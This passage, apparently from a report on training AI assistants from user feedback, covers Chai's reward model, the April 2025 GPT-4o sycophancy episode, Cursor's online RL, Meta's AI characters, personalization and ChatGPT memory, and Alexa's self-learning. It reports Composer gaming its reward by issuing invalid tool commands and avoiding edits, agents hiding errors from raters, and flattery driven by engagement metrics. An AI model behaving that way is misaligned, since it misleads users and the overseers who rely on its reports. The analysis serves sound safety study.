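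Chai used these labels to train only a reward model and left the chatbot itself unchanged. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four possible replies and the reward model selected which one to show. This is called best-of-N selection, here with N = 4. A company can add it to a chatbot or remove it in an afternoon, but must pay to generate N replies for every one that a user sees. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but adding an artificial one-second delay shortened them by 3%.

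In tests, Chai made conversations up to 70% longer. A thirty-day experiment compared different labels, with a separate group of new users for each.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model, and the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. Predicting whether the user would continue increased conversation length the most but improved retention the least. A company that looked only at conversation length would therefore have chosen the worst of the three for keeping its users. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that longer sessions can leave users no better off. One plausible reason for the weaker retention is that people often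 end conversations for reasons unrelated to the replies, while someone who asks for a new reply has rejected a particular one.

The paper is rough, with an "X" in four places where a number should be, and it gives only relative changes in retention. Chai was selling entertainment, so the retention figures measure only whether people came back, not whether the chats did them any good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

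By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI updated the model every few months by testing many small changes separately and combining the promising ones into a new version. The April update included changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company already used such ratings in training, so the new signal increased their role.

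Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but the arithmetic is the same as in Meta's experiment, where adding a third reward reduced the share of the other two even though no one had decided to make helpfulness less important.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tried them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely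 to come back to it daily.

Staff on the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said that it felt off. They thought it did too much to keep conversations going and to validate the user. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone warned of the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the impressions of a few experts.

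OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

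The A/B tests may have been right about what users liked, despite the outcry. The tests recorded how people reacted to replies in private, while the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Perhaps many others went on enjoying HH. Praise may also be less convincing once people see on social media that everyone is getting it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its own post, OpenAI is more cautious, saying that each of the combined changes may have played a part. Because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs signal contributed by itself. Meta's experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers varied only the weight on hearts.

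The rollback didn't rid ChatGPT of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, the update from late March, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Their reporting can't establish how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

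### Return visits as OpenAI's measure

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It said it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

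Return visits are a better measure than time spent, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH did well on daily return, so that measure would have favoured its release. Weekly and monthly return might work better if people tire of praise or eventually discover that the advice was bad. To find out, OpenAI would have to run each test for weeks, while updates were coming out every few months and competitors were releasing their own.

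Commercial pressure also affects how a company uses a measure like daily return. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This made daily return a target for staff as well as a sign of whether ChatGPT was useful.

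### How an A/B test can shape an assistant by itself

Ratings helped to train HH, but it beat the other candidates partly because people came back to it. A company can shape an assistant by selecting for return visits without building a reward model. Suppose it makes twenty changes in a year for unrelated reasons, including a faster search tool, a new set of standing instructions and a fix for bad formatting. It tries each change on a random group of users and keeps only the changes that increase retention. Any side effects that bring people back will accumulate, even if nobody intended or noticed them.

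Developers can use A/B tests to choose training methods as well as finished models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta switched from one reinforcement learning algorithm to another because the second produced more engagement in A/B tests.

A company could in principle run its tests on any measure, including whether the replies were correct, but there are strong reasons to expect retention to dominate. A company can count return visits automatically, and they directly affect its revenue, whereas finding out whether an answer helped requires investigation. Making the assistant more useful raises retention but is difficult. A change can also raise retention by making the assistant agree more, end every reply with another offer, say "I don't know" less often or act as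 a companion to lonely users, and the retention figure doesn't distinguish these effects from greater usefulness.

A/B tests exert only weak pressure, though. Each test ends in a decision to keep or drop one change, which is at most one bit of information, so a company that ran fifty tests a year would get at most fifty bits. By contrast, Meta's training on heart reactions ran for around 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, which amounts to about a million selections of the best reply from four. A/B tests can also only pick from versions that engineers have produced, so they are unlikely on their own to create an elaborate strategy for keeping users.

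This limit offers less protection if training has already pushed those versions in the same direction. Thumbs ratings had made agreeable replies more common in the April candidates, and the A/B test then favoured the version that users liked best. OpenAI treated the test as a check on the training, but both depended on the immediate reactions of people who couldn't easily tell good advice from flattering advice. Because the ratings and the test shared this bias, they were likely to agree even if both were wrong.

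### Cursor Tab, where users can judge what they accept

Training on feedback works much better when users can see what they are judging. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company uses these choices as a reward.

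The difficulty is that a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward will make a suggestion only then. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account. Without a factor like size, the model could score well by suggesting only closing brackets.

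Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and is ready for the next training step within two hours. It works this quickly because the training method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, and responses to an older model's gradually become misleading.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Suppose programmers accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 25 of them. They would get the same amount of help, with about 54 unwanted interruptions instead of 75.

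Acceptance of a Cursor suggestion is a closer proxy for usefulness than a heart on a Meta AI message. Programmers usually know what they were about to type, so they can judge a suggestion in a second or two, and they often run the code soon afterwards. Nearly every suggestion gets a response, whereas only one Meta AI message in 1,000 gets a heart, so Cursor isn't relying on an unusual minority who like to give ratings. Flattery also does little to get code accepted.

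Acceptance is still a proxy, because a programmer may accept a line with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. In that case the programmer is no better placed than the café owner with the wrong rent. Cursor's figures also come from its own blog post, which reports acceptance but not whether programmers finished their work faster or made fewer mistakes.

### What developers reported in 2026

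Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version trained on users' responses as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It was also 10.3% faster. Chai found that speed alone affects how long people chat, so shorter waits, rather than better code, may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

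Edit survival is a stricter test than acceptance because the user has had time to find mistakes. But the longer tasks gave the model new ways to avoid a bad score. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

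Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and won't put up with them. That is plausible for code, but Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the rate of edits. A user who gets a sensible-sounding question may not suspect that the model is avoiding the work, so a company can't count on complaints to reveal everything its reward has encouraged.

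Nie and colleagues, writing about Meta's AI characters, were more sceptical of users' reactions as a training signal. They tried five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They found the data noisy even after heavy filtering, and used only continuation and thumbs-up, and only to help choose training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, and they describe using such signals from users in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

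Engagement remained the stated goal. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the company used live tests to judge whether a new model counted as progress. Seven of the eight models released after the launch in July 2024 each did better than the version before it. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in the amount of use among those who used them at all.

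The twelfth version was the one failure. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin, but on conversations from internal testing it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the version, the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Training had found replies that the reward model overrated, and Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. The live test caught the mistake because Meta wanted engagement and the test measured it. HH was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI wanted a useful assistant and its test measured something else.

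Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has tried to keep return visits as a goal while limiting how the chatbot may pursue them. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues described a model that reads a conversation and predicts 39 things the user might do, such as gain an insight, agree, complain or come back within some number of days. They combined 26 of these predictions into one reward, with weights they chose by hand.

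Zhu and colleagues first compared different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding predicted return achieved only about half the improvement in retention that the combined reward did, probably because one reply has so little effect on whether somebody comes back next week. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the combined reward's improvement, but the simulated users gained fewer insights and wrote shorter messages. The 95% figure was predicted by another model, which Zhu and colleagues trust to rank the rewards but not to measure the differences between them. Still, it suggests that a company could get much of the available improvement in retention by rewarding agreement alone.

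Slingshot then tested the combined reward on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share who came back after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion, and they agreed with Ash more often. Zhu and colleagues count the extra agreement as an improvement, but users may agree more because the advice is better or because it is more flattering. Measuring changes in depression symptoms would help show which explanation is right, but the researchers couldn't do this at such a scale because too few users keep filling in questionnaires.

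## How feedback changes an assistant for one user

A company that trains one model on everyone's ratings gives the same assistant to the café owner, who likes encouragement, and to a neighbour who can't stand it. To treat them differently, the company has to record something about each. It can give the reward model a description of the user, so that the same reply scores high for one person and low for another. Or it can leave the assistant's model unchanged, write a user profile from past conversations and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies.

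### A reward model that takes the user as an input

An ordinary reward model gives reply y to prompt x a score, r(x, y). It predicts which of two replies people will prefer from the difference between the scores:

probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%.

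This formula has no term for the person who is choosing. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters disagree about two replies, such a model learns the share of raters who chose each one. If 70 of 100 café owners prefer the encouraging reply, the model predicts a 70% chance that any given owner will prefer it, and training pushes the assistant towards encouragement for all 100.

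The remedy is to add a description of user u, written z_u:

probability that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁, z_u) − r(x, y₂, z_u))

Here z_u is a list of numbers. With the café owner's z_u, the encouraging reply might score 3 and the blunt one 1, which gives an 88% chance that the owner prefers the encouraging reply. With the neighbour's z_u, the scores might be reversed, which gives a 12% chance that the neighbour prefers it.

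It is hard to find z_u for a user who has rated only a few replies. Li and colleagues build z_u from a part that all users share and a personal offset learned from that user's past choices. A user who wasn't in the training data gets only the shared part.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) handle new users by training a second network, the encoder, to compute z_u from two to eight choices. During training, the encoder computes z_u from a few of one rater's choices, and the reward model uses it to predict another of that rater's choices. Training adjusts both networks to reduce wrong predictions. The encoder produces a range of likely values for z_u, and a penalty keeps that range near a common starting point unless the choices support moving it. After training, the encoder can compute z_u for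 a new user who compares a few pairs of replies, without further training.

Eight choices between two replies have only 256 possible outcomes, so the encoder can't learn much about a person from them alone. It mostly matches the new user to similar raters in the training data.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. In one test, one rater always chose the more helpful reply and the other always chose the more honest one. The new reward model predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. With four kinds of rater and a smaller language model, the figures were 61% and 53%. The ordinary model did about as well as guessing, partly because the researchers had removed comparisons that all the raters agreed on. They trained only reward models in these language tests, so the results show that a few choices can help predict others, but not that anyone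 got better replies.

One risk is that if the café owner's first few choices resemble those of the simulated helpfulness rater, the reward model will give honesty less weight in every reply to the owner, including replies about the rent.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) treat each person's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that everyone shares, so the system has to learn only the weights, which it does from ten of the user's responses. In a human evaluation, people preferred the personalized replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The default replies used no information about the person, so this comparison doesn't show whether learning from ten responses works better than asking people to describe what they want.

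A user can see very little of this process. They may know they are comparing replies, but z_u is a list of numbers, none labelled "likes encouragement". A company could offer a reset that returns the café owner to the shared part of z_u. But Li and colleagues' method trains the users' lists and the language model together, so a reset wouldn't remove what the shared model had already learned from the owner's choices.

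### Learning from what users write next

People rarely rate replies, but they often ask for changes. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users asked again and gave some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. They expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

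Jin and colleagues have a language model summarize each user's past conversations as a written persona, which serves as z_u. They then create training examples in two ways. If a user asked for a change, the model rewrites its earlier reply to make that change, and training favours the rewrite over the original. If there was no follow-up, the model writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them based on the persona, and training favours the best over the worst. Every user gets the same trained model with their own persona.

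The researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users for testing. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original reply. The table shows how often o3 judged the new reply better.

| Training of a small Llama model | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
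| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| Rewrites based on users' follow-ups | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with the persona also in the prompt | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training without personas, which raised the overall figure by 15.4 points. Adding personas to the reward model raised it by another 3.4 points. Personas had a larger effect on how well replies fitted the user, adding 8.3 points. But putting the persona in the prompt made replies from every model in the experiment slightly worse at following the request, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

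The o3 model judged the new replies in place of the original users. It used each user's history to infer what they wanted, much as the training method had, so the table partly measures whether two language models interpret a person the same way. Ten people also judged 50 exchanges each and preferred the two trained versions to the untrained model 73% and 74% of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of better training in general.

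The corrections were also hard to use. Training on rewrites improved the overall result by 23.4 points with a filter for bad examples, but by only 2.5 without it. This may be partly because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's before training, so users' corrections referred to text that was no longer there. The filter also has to reject rewrites that follow a mistaken correction, such as the café owner's correction about the rent. It does this partly by scoring the original and the rewrite against the owner's persona, and a persona that describes the owner as fond of encouragement may make the mistake harder to catch.

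The personas suggest that personalization would be more useful for answer length than for tone. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 85% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 5% a casual one, so a single tone would suit most of them. They were more divided about length, with 50% preferring full answers and 36% concise ones.

A company could show users their personas and let them correct mistakes. Corrections would change how the model treats each user from then on, but the rewrites based on users' earlier conversations would still have shaped the model that everyone uses.

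### Writing a profile and putting it in the prompt

A company can also personalize an assistant without training anything. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes IRIS, which writes and revises a profile using only a person's past interactions. The table shows one round for the café owner. IRIS is a research system, so the last two columns show what a company could offer if it built a product this way.

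| What IRIS does | Example | What the owner could see | What the owner could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts observations from recent chats | "Thanked the assistant for praising the plan" | The list of observations | Any observation, by deleting it |
| Writes a one-paragraph profile for the prompt | "Prefers warm, encouraging comments on business ideas" | The paragraph | Any sentence, though a later update might restore it from the observations |
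| Predicts what the owner will prefer or write next | The owner will prefer praise to criticism | Probably nothing, since this happens in the background | Nothing directly |
| Revises the profile if the prediction was too far off | The owner asks "What am I missing?", so IRIS adds "wants to hear about risks" | The new wording | The revision, if the company keeps old versions |

IRIS also adds the user's two most recent messages to the profile word for word. It limits how far the profile's meaning can shift in a single update, to keep one odd message from changing the profile too much.

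The loop corrects the profile only when the profile predicts the owner's behaviour badly, so a profile that predicts well can keep serving the owner badly. If IRIS describes the owner as someone who likes praise, and the owner does respond well to praise, the loop has no prediction error to fix, and both the profile and the mistake about the rent remain.

Even the evidence that IRIS can predict behaviour is weak. Wu built profiles of 100 people who had posted on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and used each profile to predict a verdict on a conflict unrelated to the history behind that profile. IRIS was right 61% of the time, compared with 58% for a model with no personal information. That is a difference of three people, and the margin of error on each figure is nearly ten percentage points. A profile that was never revised scored 57%, and looking up past interactions scored 56%.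 In an earlier pilot based on old autobiographies, looking up past interactions beat IRIS at predicting which of two replies a person would prefer.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, saves short statements about a user and draws on them in later chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these statements. The 80 participants had used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, and had then donated it. Of these participants, 65 had at least one saved statement.

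Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Dash and colleagues classified the entries by searching the message before each one for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save". This search could miss requests worded differently, including those in other languages, since the expressions they list are all English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. It could also mistake a question about how to save money for a request. But even if it missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the entries unasked.

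According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review, change and delete them. The café owner could find an entry like "User prefers encouraging feedback" and remove it, which would be impossible if the preference were stored as a list of numbers. But the owner would have to think to look, and deleting the entry wouldn't change advice it had already influenced.

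About half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, most often something they wanted. Dash and colleagues also found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's documentation indicates that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. The 35% figure is approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

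Most entries reflected what the user had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as following logically from the user's words. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Dash and colleagues also report an 84% match between entries and users' histories, but this figure measures shared words, and the histories included earlier memory entries. They checked entries against conversations, not the facts, so a false entry, such as one recording the café's rent as 2,000 a year, would still count as supported if it matched what the user wrote.

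### Profiles make models agree more

An accurate profile gives a model information about what its user would like to hear. Three groups have tested whether this makes models worse at disagreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak general preference for agreement in preference data, also ran an experiment with profiles. Wang, Wu and colleagues built a test called PRISK and ran it on 13 models (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jain, Park and colleagues used real people's conversations (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025).

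| Study | Users | Baseline | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 953 synthetic personas | The same message with no profile or earlier conversation | Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points with a matching profile |
| Wang and colleagues | Profiles from Reddit posts, and synthetic ones | The same question with no profile or memories | Average results were 45.9% worse for irrelevant personal references, 41.7% worse for range of advice and 61.7% worse for sycophancy |
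| Jain and colleagues | 38 people, with two weeks of their interactions | No user context | Agreement tended to rise, most of all with memory profiles |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular persona when it shouldn't. They put a one-paragraph profile directly before each message. When the profile matched the persona, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different persona made little difference, so the increase depends on what the profile contains.

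A long conversation about maths, science and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while a long personal one increased it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different persona. When a long conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. The effect should therefore be strongest on the first question if an assistant receives the profile at the start of each chat.

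How users expressed themselves mattered more than the profile. With no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. So the café owner might gain more by asking "What am I missing?" than by deleting a stored preference for encouragement.

PRISK covers a wider range of problems. Wang and colleagues tested for irrelevant personal references with questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking, such as maths problems. They tested the range of advice by combining 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, pooling a model's suggestions to all the personas, and marking which ones would be useful to each. They then checked how many of the useful suggestions each persona received. For example, a café owner whose profile mentions anxiety about money might never hear about a loan that would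 suit them. Counting only useful suggestions is fairer than counting all of them, since personalization is partly meant to leave out useless ones.

PRISK's percentages probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues made sure that the stored memories were related to each question but contained nothing that would help answer it. One of their sycophancy scores also measures how far a reply shifts towards the user's preferences compared with the reply given without context, which gives the baseline an advantage. The three percentages summarize different scores, so the 61.7% can't be compared with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 6.97 points.

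Jain and colleagues' study is small, but the context it gave models came from real use. Besides agreement, they measured whether models adopted the user's point of view. This increased only when a model could accurately infer that view from the context, which is consistent with the difference between matching and mismatched profiles. More accurate profiles may therefore increase sycophancy as well as improve personalization. They could also make it easier for a model to single out vulnerable users.

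Studies can differ on whether the same reply is a success. If the café owner's history shows that they like encouragement, a reply that praises the plan and omits the rent would score well on Jin and colleagues' measure of fit, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader would mark it as inappropriate agreement. A company that tests only for fit could improve its score by making its assistant agree inappropriately more often.

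Simulated users can't show which result matters more to people. They let researchers change the profile while holding everything else constant, but their preferences are whatever the researchers wrote down or a language model inferred. Real memories are less complete than a synthetic profile, and real people change their minds, lie to their assistants and sometimes edit what the company has stored. A simulated café owner also doesn't have to pay the missing 22,000, so the simulation can't show whether the owner would still want encouragement after finding out what it cost.

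## When learning from feedback rewards the absence of complaints

Users don't react to most replies, so a company that trains an assistant on feedback has to decide how to score silence. That decision largely determines whether the training rewards the absence of complaints.

| How the company scores silence | Example | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | Meta's reward model, which labelled a reply without a heart 0 | More hearts |
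| Not at all | Training only on replies that users rated | A larger share of thumbs-up among the ratings |
| As success | Counting a reply as good unless the user rephrases, interrupts or leaves | Fewer complaints |

A company directly rewards the absence of complaints only if it counts silence as success. Under Meta's scheme, a reply that drew no complaints earned no reward unless a user liked it enough to give it a heart.

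Training an assistant only on rated replies can indirectly reward the absence of complaints. Suppose one style of reply gets 4 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down per 1,000 replies, so 33% of its ratings are positive. If a blander style gets 4 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, 67% of its ratings are positive, even though the same number of users liked it.

### How Alexa learned from repeated requests

Amazon was counting users' silence as success in Alexa, its voice assistant, years before ChatGPT existed. If Alexa misheard "play Imagine Dragons" as "play maj and dragons", it apologized for not finding the artist. Some users then gave up, while others repeated the name more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues at Amazon, 2019) explains how the company collected such corrections from millions of customers so that Alexa could replace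 a bad request with a better one before acting on it.

The system learned the replacements from three months of anonymized logs:

1. It divided the logs into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the one before.
2. It converted each request into an interpretation, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request counted together.
3. It gave each session an ending. The ending was failure if the user interrupted with something like "stop", or gave up after Alexa had failed to handle the request. Otherwise it was success, since "success is defined as the absence of failure".
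4. It counted how often each interpretation led to each other interpretation and to each ending.

These counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. Success and failure are "absorbing" states, which means that a session ends when it reaches one of them. The system then scored every possible replacement t for an original request s:

score = P(success right after t) × sum over n of P(reaching t from s in n steps)

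Suppose that after Alexa mishears a request as "play maj and dragons", 40% of users give up and 60% say "play imagine dragons". Of the sessions where users try again, 90% end without a sign of failure. The misheard request never succeeds by itself, so it scores 0, while the replacement scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The next time Alexa mishears the name this way, it plays Imagine Dragons at once.

In an A/B test of more than two weeks, the replacements reduced the rate of defective requests by more than 30%. Amazon measured defects with a model that looked at the user's request and Alexa's response, so this result depends partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. But people also checked 5,679 replacements for Amazon and judged 93.4% of them accurate. Replacements that improved the customer's experience outnumbered those that made it worse by about twelve to one.

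Some of the mistakes came from treating a lack of complaints as success. The system learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for Carter Four, an earlier album. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that the original request may have been failing for part of the three months, so users asked for something similar instead. The system recorded a success because they didn't object to the other album.

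The system also changed the evidence it learned from. Once Alexa replaces a request, customers react to the replacement, and the logs no longer show how well the original request would have worked. Alexa might keep playing Carter Four long after the newer album became available. A later Amazon paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), describes a version that accounts for its own replacements. This version reduced defects by up to 31% and adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

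A user's silence is fairly good evidence that a music player chose the right song, because the user would notice a wrong one within seconds. It would be worse evidence that a chat assistant had answered well. In Amazon's scheme, a user giving up counts as a failure only if Alexa has failed to handle the request, and Alexa usually tells the user when it has. A chat assistant trained this way could raise its score by never telling users that it had failed. Alexa's system had little opportunity to do this, because it chose among requests that customers had already made and didn't write the replies.

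### How complaints can fall while faults rise

A user complains about a fault only if the reply has one, the user notices it, and the user bothers to report it. Some users also complain about replies that are true but unwelcome. So for any number of replies:

complaints = replies × P(fault) × P(noticed) × P(reported) + complaints about unwelcome truths

P(noticed) is the share of faults that users notice, and P(reported) is the share of noticed faults that they report. The table uses invented numbers to compare two assistants.

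| Per 1,000 replies | Candid assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 50 | 150 |
| Share of faults noticed | 60% | 10% |
| Share of noticed faults reported | 10% | 10% |
| Complaints about faults | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unwelcome truths | 100 | 0 |
| Share of unwelcome truths that draw a complaint | 5% | – |
| Complaints about unwelcome truths | 5 | 0 |
| **All complaints** | **8** | **1.5** |

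The agreeable assistant has three times as many faults as the candid one but gets about four-fifths fewer complaints. Its users notice fewer faults because many of its faults consist of agreeing with what they already believe, as with the café owner's rent. The candid assistant states its assumptions, so users can find more of its mistakes.

Making it easier to complain doesn't help. If users report 20% of the faults they notice instead of 10%, the candid assistant gets 11 complaints and the agreeable one gets 3. Even if users reported every fault they noticed, the candid assistant would get 35 complaints and the agreeable one 15.

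It helps if users notice more faults. If users of both assistants noticed every fault, the candid assistant would get 10 complaints and the agreeable one 15, so the worse assistant would get more complaints. With the candid assistant's figures unchanged, users would have to notice more than 53% of the agreeable assistant's faults for it to get more complaints than the candid one. Noticing that many is plausible for songs and for code that crashes, but less so for business plans.

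### Why hidden faults can win

The formula shows that an assistant can gain by hiding faults, but training might still favour fixing them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system does. The rater sees some observations, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the behaviour that seems better given that belief. Training on these choices therefore favours whatever looks best. Averaged over many tasks:

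apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, it must have a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour. By the equation, this can happen only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. The second is overjustification, in which a system sacrifices some real performance to prove that it did good work. By their theorem, at least one of these must occur if the same events always produce the same observations.

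In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can turn off error messages, so that a failed installation looks the same as one it never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the clean log gets a better rating than a log with an error message, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. An overly suspicious rater assumes that the agent didn't try to install anything, so the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

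A company could correct for some of this if it knew what raters saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Ratings can also lack information the company needs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the company can't learn from ratings of logs how much the rater would mind the agent doing so.

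This correction would be hard to apply to the café owner. The company would have to know that the owner wrongly believes the rent is 2,000 a year, and if it knew that, it could tell the owner that the figure is wrong.

### Training on simulated users

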